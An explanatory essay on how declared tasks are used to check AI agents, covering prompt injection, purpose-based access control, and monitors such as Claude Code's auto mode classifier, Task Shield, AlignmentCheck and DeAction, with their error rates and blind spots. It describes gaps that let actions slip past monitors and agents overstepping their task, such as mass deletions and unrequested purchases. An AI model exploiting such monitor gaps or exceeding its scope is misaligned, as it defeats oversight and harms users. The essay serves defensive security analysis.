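# Declared tasks as a security boundary: how stated goals are used to check AI agents, and how they are gamed

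## What a declared task is and why security checks rely on it

A declared task is a statement of what a session or an action is for, which someone later uses to judge the actions taken. Security designers rely on declared tasks where access rights are too coarse to separate proper use from misuse. Hospitals and police forces ask staff for a reason before they open a record, and companies that deploy AI agents now run similar checks on them.

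Suppose an electricity company connects an AI customer-support agent to its billing system. The agent's declared task is to resolve the billing complaint in ticket 4471. The company lets it read every customer's account, because the next ticket could come from any of them. When the agent opens the complainant's account, it is doing its job. If it opens a neighbour's account, the database still returns the page because the login is valid. Only the declared task marks the second read as wrong. Announcing joint guidance with partner agencies in four other countries, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) listed privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that nobody granted, among the risks of AI agents. The agent can read the neighbour's account without privilege escalation, because the company has already given it access.

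### Agents, permissions and monitors

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as read files, send mail or run commands. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes an agent as working in a loop. A program gives a language model the available context, including the request and any earlier results. The model selects a tool, and the program feeds the tool's result back to the model. This repeats until some condition ends the run. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand, so on ticket 4471 the agent might compare two meter readings, find an uncorrected estimated bill and issue a credit, or it might take a quite different route.

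Permissions are what an identity, such as the agent's login, can technically do, regardless of the task. The scope of a declared task is the set of actions and resources that the task allows. The support agent's permissions cover every account, while the scope of ticket 4471 includes only one account, its meter readings and the tariff used to calculate the bill. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and what it has authority to do with them.

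The monitor is the person, program or model that decides whether an action fits the declared task. Its false negative rate is the share of actions it should stop that it lets through. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions it blocks or flags.

A monitor can't reliably identify harmful actions from the actions alone, so it needs a declared task to compare them with. Research on prompt injection, the planting of instructions in content an agent reads to redirect it from its task, gives fairly clear evidence of this. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), one author went through all 45 attacks in two test suites, AgentDojo and WASP, and tried to write for each an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would want the same thing done. The author succeeded for all 45. For example, sending a person's passport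 and bank details to an outside address is an attack in AgentDojo, but it is also part of preparing a visa application through an agency the user hired. Scenarios invented by one researcher can't show how often such requests are innocent, but they do show that the same action can be either an attack or a legitimate request.

### Where declarations come from

In the simplest case, the declared task is the user's request. Kasselman and colleagues call an agent's task its Mission and say it may come from a user, a system such as a batch job, or another agent, usually in natural language. Their draft does not specify how to turn that description into access rights.

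The older form is a reason field, where a member of staff types or picks a reason and the system stores it with the query. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a more elaborate form, a session record, for OAuth, the standard by which a user gives software limited access through tokens. The software submits a structured description of the task, with its goal, target resources and constraints. A server works out what access the task needs, a human approves it, and every later token refers back to the approved record. The proposal addresses a gap in current practice, where nothing checks that an agent with valid tokens and in-scope requests is still pursuing the task the user approved.

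Organizations also declare standing purposes. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) combines company policy, the responsibilities of the agent's role and the developer's configuration into a profile of what the agent is for. A monitor could learn from such a profile that the support agent handles bills and does not do marketing, but the profile would not specify ticket 4471.

Declarations also pass through several people and programs. A customer writes a complaint, an intake program files it as ticket 4471, and a dispatching agent tells the support agent to resolve it. The declarer is whoever states the task, here the dispatching agent, but the content of the declaration came from a customer whom nobody at the company has met.

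Even an unverified declaration is useful as a record. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for the point that a declaration gives reviewers a text written before the event to compare with what happened afterwards. The paper also reports that its first prototype verified only the statement of intent, so a different action could replace the approved one before execution. The designers concluded that the check must cover the exact action about to run.

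### Purpose-based access control

Database researchers worked on this problem two decades ago, with human users in mind. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, label data with its intended purposes and compare these with the access purpose of each request. Purposes form a tree that runs from general to specific, so that direct marketing sits under marketing, and marketing by e-mail under direct marketing. A label has a set A of allowed purposes and a set P of prohibited ones. A request with stated purpose p complies with the label when

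p ∈ A↓ and p ∉ P↕

where A↓ is A together with everything beneath it in the tree, and P↕ is P together with everything above and beneath it. Suppose a label allows all purposes except third-party marketing. A request for "administration" complies. A request for "marketing" fails, because the prohibited purpose sits beneath it. The rule therefore works against vague requests: anyone who states the most general purpose in the tree fails as soon as the data carries a single prohibition.

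Users state their own purpose, and the system checks that their role entitles them to it, sometimes under conditions. In one of the paper's examples, only e-marketing team members who handle service updates may give service updates as their purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. Neither check tests whether the stated purpose is the user's actual reason for looking at the data.

Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009) later objected, in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, that trusting the requester "does not prevent a user from claiming a false purpose". They found roles a poor substitute, since the same physician may read the same file once for treatment and once for research. Rath and Colin (2013) repeated the objection in *Towards purpose enforcement model for privacy-aware usage control policy in distributed healthcare* and named Byun and colleagues as an example of self-declaration.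 That is a little unfair, since Byun and colleagues also check the requester's role, but this check only limits which false purposes a given person can state. Rath and Colin distinguished verifying that a claimed purpose exists for the requested data from validating that it holds at the time of use, and they considered validation an open question.

Jafari and colleagues noticed another gap, which matters more for ticket 4471. The purpose models they knew of recorded only the category of a purpose, but a customer who gives a bookshop an address "for delivery" means the delivery of one particular book. At the electricity company, the complainant's and the neighbour's accounts would both be labelled "billing", so a support worker who states "billing" passes the check for both. If the declared task names the ticket, the check can distinguish the two accounts.

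Their remedy was to have the system infer a request's purpose from the workflow it occurs in, instead of asking for it. For example, a blood test inside a treatment process is for treatment. This requires an organization to do all its work through fixed workflows and, as Rath and Colin pointed out, fails for purposes that have no natural workflow. Agents make this problem worse because they choose their steps as they go.

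Recent agent designs have returned to using the stated request to limit what an agent can do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the agent's existing permissions, so that a tool stays unavailable when the request gives no grounds for using it. The paper presents the certificate as evidence for one bounded decision about an action, not as proof that every later use of the data will respect the purpose.

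### Four ways a declaration fails

Any flaw in a declaration also affects a monitor that compares actions with it. The declaration may be false or vague, it may expand after work has begun, or it may come from someone with no authority to set the task.

Suppose an employee of an electricity company wants to find out whether a former partner has moved house. The employee opens a session on the ex-partner's account and says the task is to resolve a billing complaint, but there is no complaint. A declared task that sounds legitimate but isn't the real purpose is a pretext. Asking for more detail does little by itself to prevent this, because a liar can invent details. The company needs to check the declared task against a fact the employee doesn't control, such as whether a customer filed the complaint.

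"Help customers with their accounts", on the other hand, may be sincere. But it is a vague declaration, meaning one that excludes few or none of the actions the monitor should stop. It covers the neighbour's account and everyone else's. The declaration is true, so checking its truth doesn't help the company stop those actions. Vagueness also helps a liar by leaving fewer details to keep consistent.

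Broadening is any widening of the declared task, or of how the monitor or agent interprets it, after work has begun. It can happen in good faith. While working on ticket 4471, the agent might find readings which suggest that an engineer swapped two meters. Opening the neighbour's account could then be the right way to settle the complaint, or it could be where a task about one account becomes an investigation of the whole street. Siu and colleagues give a similar case, in which a support agent investigates why one user cannot log in. They count looking up account flags as a legitimate expansion. If the agent decides that the password policy is at fault and starts changing the rules for other users, it has taken on a different objective that nobody authorized.

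A landlord might ask the agent to resolve a complaint about a tenant's bill. The complaint is real, and the request names one account and never changes, but the landlord isn't the account holder and has no authority to set the task. Siu and colleagues treat this as a violation in its own right. It can also arise between agents. For example, a dispatching agent whose job is to assign tickets may have no authority to order refunds.

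### Dishonest declarers and hijacked agents

All of these faults lie in the declaration or its handling, but a prompt injection attack can work even when the declaration is sound. Suppose an honest employee gives the support agent ticket 4471. The agent opens an attachment in which an outsider has planted instructions, and it goes on to read the neighbour's account. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outsider needs no access to the employee or the model, only influence over something the agent will read. The agent then uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who has none, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes language models as an "inherently confusable deputy"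 because they do not inherently separate instructions from data.

The declared task is a good reference point for detecting a hijacked agent, because the hijacker didn't write it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) faults several earlier defences for checking whether retrieved text looks like an injection. The attacker controls that text and can rewrite it. The paper argues that it is better to check whether the agent's next action stays aligned with "the trusted user task".

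The assumption that the user's task can be trusted recurs across the field. Kashyap and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the user's task. *Trident* (2026), another defence, trusts the user's direct instructions and does not consider attacks made through them. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the user's request is the only trusted statement of intent, and the test suite *AgentSecBench* (2026) assumes that the request is benign. This is sensible for a programmer running a coding assistant on their own machine, but it limits what the results mean. Argus, the system that Kashyap and colleagues built, achieved a defence success rate of between 61.1% and 100% across four models, on a benchmark with 126 attack runs. The attacks were injections, so these figures don't measure how well Argus would work against a user who lies about the task.

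*APEX* (2026) describes a defence called MELON, which replays what the agent has read under a neutral prompt instead of the user's task. If the same tool call appears again, the retrieved content must have caused it, so MELON flags the call. If the employee with the pretext asks for the ex-partner's account, the call comes from the user's task, so it should not appear in the replay and MELON would have no reason to flag it. *APEX* concludes more generally that such criteria "measure what drove an action, not what the user authorized".

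Siu and colleagues make the same division on theoretical grounds. Checking who issued a command can expose an injected instruction, but it doesn't detect an authenticated user's forbidden objective. They also distinguish between whether an action serves the current objective and whether anyone authorized that objective, since an action can serve an objective that nobody authorized. A good pretext may pass both checks because it states an objective the company approves of.

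Some work does cover hostile declarers. A companion paper, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), counts people who write malicious requests among its attackers. *AgentBouncer* (2026) takes a middle position, assuming that the user submits a legitimate task but that an attacker may have written parts of its description. The electricity company's situation is close to this when an employee or a dispatching agent passes on a stranger's complaint. If customers can also give the agent tasks directly, the stranger is the declarer, and the company cannot assume that the declaration is honest.

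## How a monitor compares an action with the declared task

When the support agent on ticket 4471 asks to open an account, a monitor can hold the call before the database runs it and compare it with the declared task and part of the session so far. If the call doesn't fit, the monitor blocks it, and the agent either tries something else or hands the matter to a person. Monitors differ widely in how much of the session they read, and this affects which mistakes they make.

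### The whole course of action and the single step

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu and colleagues break the comparison into two judgments. Both start from an objective, o₀, which a function extracts from the user's prompt. Task alignment concerns the trajectory, meaning the actions and results so far:

H_Tr(trajectory, o₀) = 1 if the course of action as a whole serves o₀, and 0 if it doesn't.

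Action alignment concerns the next action, a:

H_a(a, trajectory, o₀) = 1 if this particular action contributes to o₀, and 0 if it doesn't.

Their running example is a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients, so it searches for recipes, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. Both functions return 1 throughout. But suppose the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, and the assistant starts browsing cookware and adds a skillet to the cart. It has widened the purchase without being told to, and H_Tr drops to 0.

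Suppose the user asked only for recipe suggestions. H_a is 0 if the assistant queries the user's medical records. It is also 0 if the assistant turns on the microphone to record conversation in the room, even though the recording might reveal useful ingredients and the session is still about recipes. A monitor that checks only the session's general topic would miss the microphone use, and one that checks only single steps might miss the skillet, since opening one page of cookware looks harmless.

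Choosing between 0 and 1 can take a lot of judgment. For example, a user with kidney disease who asks for a "healthy" recipe might well want the agent to take their medical record into account. Siu and colleagues call these functions oracles because they specify what a monitor would need to know but not how to find it out. A language model can approximate them, but Siu and colleagues regard doing so accurately as an open problem.

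The paper's formula also depends on H_a more than its examples suggest. It treats an action as secure only if H_Tr and H_a are both 1 and further conditions hold, including that every source of the instruction is authenticated or H_a is 1. Since the formula already requires H_a to be 1, this condition can never fail by itself. In one example, an instruction on a recipe website specifies which payment card the assistant should use. The paper counts this as a violation but sets H_a to 1 because the purchase serves the task, so the formula as written would allow the purchase. To catch it, a monitor would have to judge the call together with its details, checking whether the task justifies paying with this card as well as whether it justifies paying.

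### What auto mode reads

The best documented monitor of this kind in everyday use is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the programmer to approve commands and file changes, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions, using a language model instructed to allow or block each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for several subscription plans in August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

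The declared task is whatever the user has typed during the session. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, which Anthropic removes.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they could lead it to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It also removes tool results because they can contain injected instructions. If a file tells the agent to post the user's credentials to an outside address, the classifier can judge the action without seeing the file, since posting the credentials there conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

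Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, it can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job looked up the job number or made it up, unless the user mentioned the number. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying alternatives. When it added the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, where an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. When it removed the user's messages, leaving only tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

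The last result shows that, in this test, the classifier could recognize danger without the user's words but needed them to identify when an alarming action was legitimate. The declared task mostly served as a source of exceptions, which means it can also introduce mistakes.

File reads, searches and edits inside the project directory go through automatically, without reaching the classifier. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and work the agent hands to other agents. It compares each action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorized. The standard for authorization is stricter than H_a. An action may contribute to the user's goal and still fail, because anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For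 instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion.

The exemptions suit programming, where most damage comes from changing things and people can review edits afterwards. But at the electricity company, a monitor that skips reads would never check the agent's access to the neighbour's account.

Even for programming, the exemption for edits leaves a gap. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorized. Agents that couldn't find the expected command-line tool often edited files instead. According to besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, these edits made up 93 of the state-changing actions, or 36.8%, and the classifier checked none of them. The exemption was still in place in October, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026)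 compared auto mode with other approval systems.

### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| | False positive rate on 10,000 real calls | False negative rate on 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
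|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic employees at work. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The leaks were artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

Adding the second stage cuts mistaken blocks by a factor of about twenty, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. A designer who worries more about missing these actions than about interrupting legitimate work could use only the first stage, but it would block about one legitimate call in twelve.

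The 17% figure deserves the most attention because it comes from actions an agent really attempted. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about nine misses in only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected a dangerous action, such as a deletion or an overwrite of shared code history, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't help much either, because the classifier had already detected them.

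More context did help with a different set of failures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. This is consistent with the decision to hide the agent's explanations, because the classifier received facts about the repository rather than the agent's account of them.

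After a block, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way to proceed without working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, or the run ends if no user is present. The agent therefore usually needs one retry after a mistaken block, which makes a cautious monitor much less disruptive.

The number of blocks is a poor measure of how useful a monitor is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 legitimate calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. To judge the monitor's usefulness, Gusto would need to know how many of its blocks were correct.

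### Auto mode compared with human approval

A miss rate of 17% looks better when compared with how people do the same job. For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

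The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

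None of the testers had their own code at stake, so programmers at work might look more carefully, although Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. The larger limitation is that the commands were blatantly dangerous and nothing the testers had said seemed to authorize them. The study therefore left out cases where the user's words appear to cover the action, which is where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

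Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The difference is in the same direction, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

Good evidence shows that auto mode works better than approving requests out of habit, but it doesn't show that the classifier works better than a person who reads each request. Anthropic conceded in its account of the design that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

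### Task Shield, AlignmentCheck and Chrome's critic

Other designers have let the monitor read the material that Anthropic hides. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents an early example, a defense against prompt injection called Task Shield. It first turns the user's instructions into a list of goals. It then checks every later instruction, whether in the agent's plan, in a tool call or in text that a tool returned. A language model scores how much the instruction contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and Task Shield adds up the scores. It treats the instruction as misaligned only if the total is 0, so an instruction that contributes even slightly to one goal passes.

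A monitor that reads tool results can allow some tasks that auto mode's classifier would struggle to recognize. If a user says "complete my to-do list", the list supplies the tasks, and a monitor that can't read it can't connect paying a bill with the request. But if the monitor accepts tasks from the list, anyone who can edit the list can add to the agent's work.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. Under that attack, agents also completed 70% of their users' tasks instead of 50%. But the attack texts were fixed in advance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested other defences against attackers who could revise their texts after seeing the results. On one model, each defence's highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.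 Task Shield's 2% is probably best read as its result against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, goes further than Task Shield by reading the agent's private reasoning. It checks the entire record of a session against the user's stated objective, looking for contradictions and changes of goal, according to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*. In tests on a private dataset, it detected 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) released it as part of a larger security package and called it "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*. The full package cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, but task completion fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026).

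Meta and Anthropic made opposite choices about whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning, but they were trying to catch different failures. An agent that has taken up an outsider's goal may mention that goal in its reasoning before it does anything suspicious. An overeager agent is more likely to give a plausible justification for going too far, and a monitor that reads the justification may accept it.

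*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a check in Google's browser much like auto mode's. Chrome's agent plans by reading web pages, which exposes it to injected instructions. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, examines each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered web content. After a veto, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user if its proposals keep failing. A variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent goes there.

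Chrome supplements this comparison with user approval. The agent has to ask the user before it visits a banking or medical site, and it tries to stop for permission before a purchase or a message, even if these fit the task. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, confirms that the critic is part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Neither Google post gives an error rate. Parker says Google measures its defences with automated attacks but doesn't report the results, so outsiders can't compare the critic with auto mode.

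### Detecting off-task actions on a computer screen

Most of these tests count successful attacks. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead labelled individual actions, which lets readers calculate both kinds of error. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They call an action aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned.

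Their benchmark contains 2,264 actions from 558 sessions. Three annotators judged each action and agreed closely. They labelled 1,000 actions as misaligned, of which 562 followed injected instructions, 210 were harmful mistakes and 228 were irrelevant. Harmful mistakes rarely happen on their own, so the researchers also produced some by inserting plausible wrong turns into ordinary sessions.

The DeAction detector has two stages, like auto mode. A quick check passes actions that clearly belong to the task, and a slower analysis examines the rest, predicting what each would do. With its best model, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. That works out to a false negative rate of 23% and a false positive rate of about 7%.

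Task Shield did much worse on the same actions. Depending on the model it ran on, it missed 11% to 31% of the misaligned actions and flagged 37% to 66% of the legitimate ones. Ning and colleagues had to adapt it from text to screens, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, a monitor can evidently keep the attack success rate low while still flagging many legitimate actions.

Even a 7% false-alarm rate may be too high in practice. Nearly half the actions in the benchmark are misaligned. If only one in a hundred were, DeAction would raise about nine false alarms for every correct one. DeAction reduces this problem by sending the agent an explanation with each refusal. In live tests it flagged 16% of steps, and the agents revised 78% of these into acceptable actions. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate of attacks fell from 60% to 6%, while the success rate on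 ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7%.

DeAction worked worst when it was given only the agent's past actions. Adding screenshots helped, and adding short written summaries of each step helped more. This looks like the opposite of Anthropic's finding that extra material hurts. The results probably differ because the text of a shell command conveys most of its meaning, while a monitor can't interpret a click at a certain position without knowing what was on the screen.

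### Blocking information that the task needs

A monitor can also hold an agent to the declared task so strictly that the agent can't complete it. Users leave out information, and agents find it in files, error messages and documentation. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks around this problem. They removed necessary information from each request and put it where the agent would naturally find it, next to a distractor instruction unrelated to the task.

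In one task, the user wants the agent to recover missing database records. The agent can learn from the cue that the database's log is corrupted and that there should be 11 records. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file, which is harmless but not something the user asked for.

The benchmark's score is T = U × R. U is how often an agent completes the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it can solve with full instructions. R is the share of distractors that it sees and ignores. GPT-5.5 had the highest U of the ten agents, 85%, but it ignored only 27% of distractors and so scored 23%. Evidently an agent can be very good at finishing the declared task but poor at limiting itself to that task. Claude Opus 4.7 had a U of 77%, but it ignored 94% of distractors and scored 72%.

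Mavali and colleagues then added six defences against prompt injection. All of them made agents follow fewer distractors, but they generally suppressed useful cues as well. In the worst case, a defence that rewrites suspicious text removed the cues along with the distractors. It cut the share of distractors that GPT-5.4 mini followed from 65% to 3%, and the share of tasks it solved from 36% to 1%.

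Task Shield was a partial exception with GPT-5.4 mini, where it cut distractors to 7% and still let the agent solve 33% of tasks. The benefit didn't carry over to two other models. Task Shield uses the model it protects as the judge, so it works only if that model can tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones.

The benchmark is deliberately difficult for these defences, because the researchers removed the information that would have shown the cue to be relevant. But people do make requests that leave out such information. Distractors were also harder to reject when they resembled the task. The model MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88% of those with no task-specific content but only 50% of those that closely matched the work. A monitor that checks whether an instruction seems related to the declared task would probably also accept distractors that resemble it.

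### The declarer's honesty

All these tests treat the declared task as correct, as does much other research on prompt injection. Ning and colleagues require that an action have no unauthorized consequences, which could in theory cover a dishonest request, but none of their three categories of misaligned action includes such a request. In the framework from Siu and colleagues, the only test of o₀ itself is whether it belongs to a set of objectives that the agent may pursue, so an invented billing complaint would pass.

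A check in *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access different defences leave open, shows how much a monitor's verdicts can depend on the user's words. The researchers needed Claude Code to propose particular calls so that they could record auto mode's verdicts. When they put the instruction to propose them in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, auto mode allowed some calls and denied others. When they put the same instruction in the user's input, it allowed every call they presented. This is consistent with auto mode's design, because its classifier uses the user's messages to determine what the user has authorized.

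Some limits can apply regardless of what task the user declares. By August 2026 Anthropic had introduced "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders. An electricity company could make similar rules, but it couldn't forbid its agent to open customer accounts. If an employee invents a complaint about an ex-partner's bill, opening the ex-partner's account serves the declared task, and all of these tests would score the monitor's approval as correct.

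## Deciding what a declaration may permit

A company can't safely grant access just because an agent declares a task, expecting to catch liars later. The agent's conduct can show that a declaration was false, but it can't confirm that one was true. If an agent asks to open an account to handle a billing complaint, for example, nothing it does afterwards can prove that the complaint was genuine.

### Purpose as part of a plan

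Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, use hospital privacy rules as their main example. They define an action as being for a purpose if and only if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as fully as possible. The plan may fail. A physician who sends an X-ray to a specialist to get a diagnosis is acting for treatment even if the specialist finds nothing. The action also needn't be the only option, since the physician might have ordered an MRI scan instead. But if the physician could treat the patient just as well without the action, it is redundant and therefore not for treatment.

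To make this precise, they use a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of affairs, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. It also gives every action a reward r, which measures how well the action serves one particular purpose. Later rewards count for less, so the value of a plan is

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and E means the expected value. Someone who cares only about that purpose follows a plan with the highest value and leaves out redundant actions.

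This seems to match what most people mean by "purpose". Tschantz and colleagues described a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a policy that allows this only for treatment. They analysed answers from 187 people. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, only 24% said so. However, the respondents knew the case worker's plan, which an auditor usually doesn't.

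### What an auditor can prove

In the paper's main example, a physician refers a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. There is a 90% chance that the physician can make the diagnosis from the X-ray alone and a 10% chance that the practice's test is needed. A diagnosis has a reward of 12. Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear enough for a diagnosis and the physician referred it anyway. The referral delayed the diagnosis by one step, which reduced its value from 12γ to 12γ², or from 10.8 to 9.7 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. No optimal plan for treatment includes that step, so the auditor has proved a violation.

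If the X-ray was unclear, the referral fits a plan for treatment. It also earns the physician a fee, and no one can tell from the log whether the physician wanted the treatment or the fee. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

The same reasoning applies to any log. Let L be the set of courses of action that could have produced the log, and let B(p) be the set that someone planning only for purpose p might follow. If L and B(p) don't overlap, the person wasn't acting only for p. If B(p) contains all of L, the person may still have been acting for a forbidden purpose q, because B(q) can contain the same courses. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove compliance.

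The physician example has a small mistake. The paper claims that a physician who wants only the fee could follow the same strategy as an honest one. Under the paper's own rewards, that physician would refer clear X-rays too, and would have no reason to make a diagnosis after collecting the fee. The conclusion still holds because people rarely have a single motive. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier report on this work by the same three researchers, acknowledges that most people under audit pursue several purposes at once. A physician who wants the fee but also treats patients properly can leave the same log as one who never thinks about the fee.

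The same problem arises with the employee who wants to know whether a former partner has moved. The employee tells the support agent to resolve a complaint about an overestimated bill on the ex-partner's account. In an honest plan, the agent opens the account, compares the meter readings and corrects the bill. The dishonest plan also begins with opening the account, and it may end there if the page shows the ex-partner's current address. When the agent opens the account, the company therefore can't tell which plan the employee had.

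Other actions may reveal more about the agent's real goal. If the agent also listed the customer's previous addresses, an auditor could argue that no good plan for correcting a meter reading includes that step. But the auditor would need to know the details of the complaint. In a dispute over a final bill, the date of a move affects the amount, so an honest employee might need the same information.

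Missing actions can be informative too. Jafari and colleagues observe that a purpose can commit people to later steps, so someone who withdraws money to buy books should then buy them. If an agent opens an account to resolve a complaint but never looks at the bill, the company has reason to ask why, but it doesn't have proof of misuse, because honest work also gets interrupted.

Reading the agent's reasoning, as Meta's AlignmentCheck does, wouldn't expose the employee either. The employee is trying to find the ex-partner, but the agent was only told to resolve a billing complaint, so that is all it plans to do.

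Tschantz and colleagues aren't very worried about such cases, because the person is "still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". This is a fair answer for the physician, whose patient gets a necessary test, but not when the harm comes from what someone learns. Their follow-up, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), extends the planning definition from actions to the use of information. But the employee can still remember an address and use it after work, when the company keeps no log.

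### Narrowing permissions without adding to them

A company that can't confirm declarations shouldn't let them create access. If P is the set of actions that the agent's permissions allow, and T is the scope of the declared task, the agent should be able to take only the actions in

P ∩ T

A false or vague declaration can make T very large, but the result never exceeds P, so lying gains nothing beyond what the agent's permissions already allowed.

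This rule limits the damage from a lie but doesn't prevent all of it, since an employee who invents a complaint can still choose any customer's account. A false declaration can gain anything in P that an honest one wouldn't, so the company should keep P small. It should also treat a missing declaration as an empty T, or people who state no task will get more access than people who state one honestly.

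Claude Code's auto mode doesn't follow this rule, since the user's words can turn a refusal into permission.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that limiting permissions to the current task is more practical for AI agents than it was for people. Companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable or evasive it is. This is a good argument for withholding credentials, but it doesn't cover those the software would grant for a false task.

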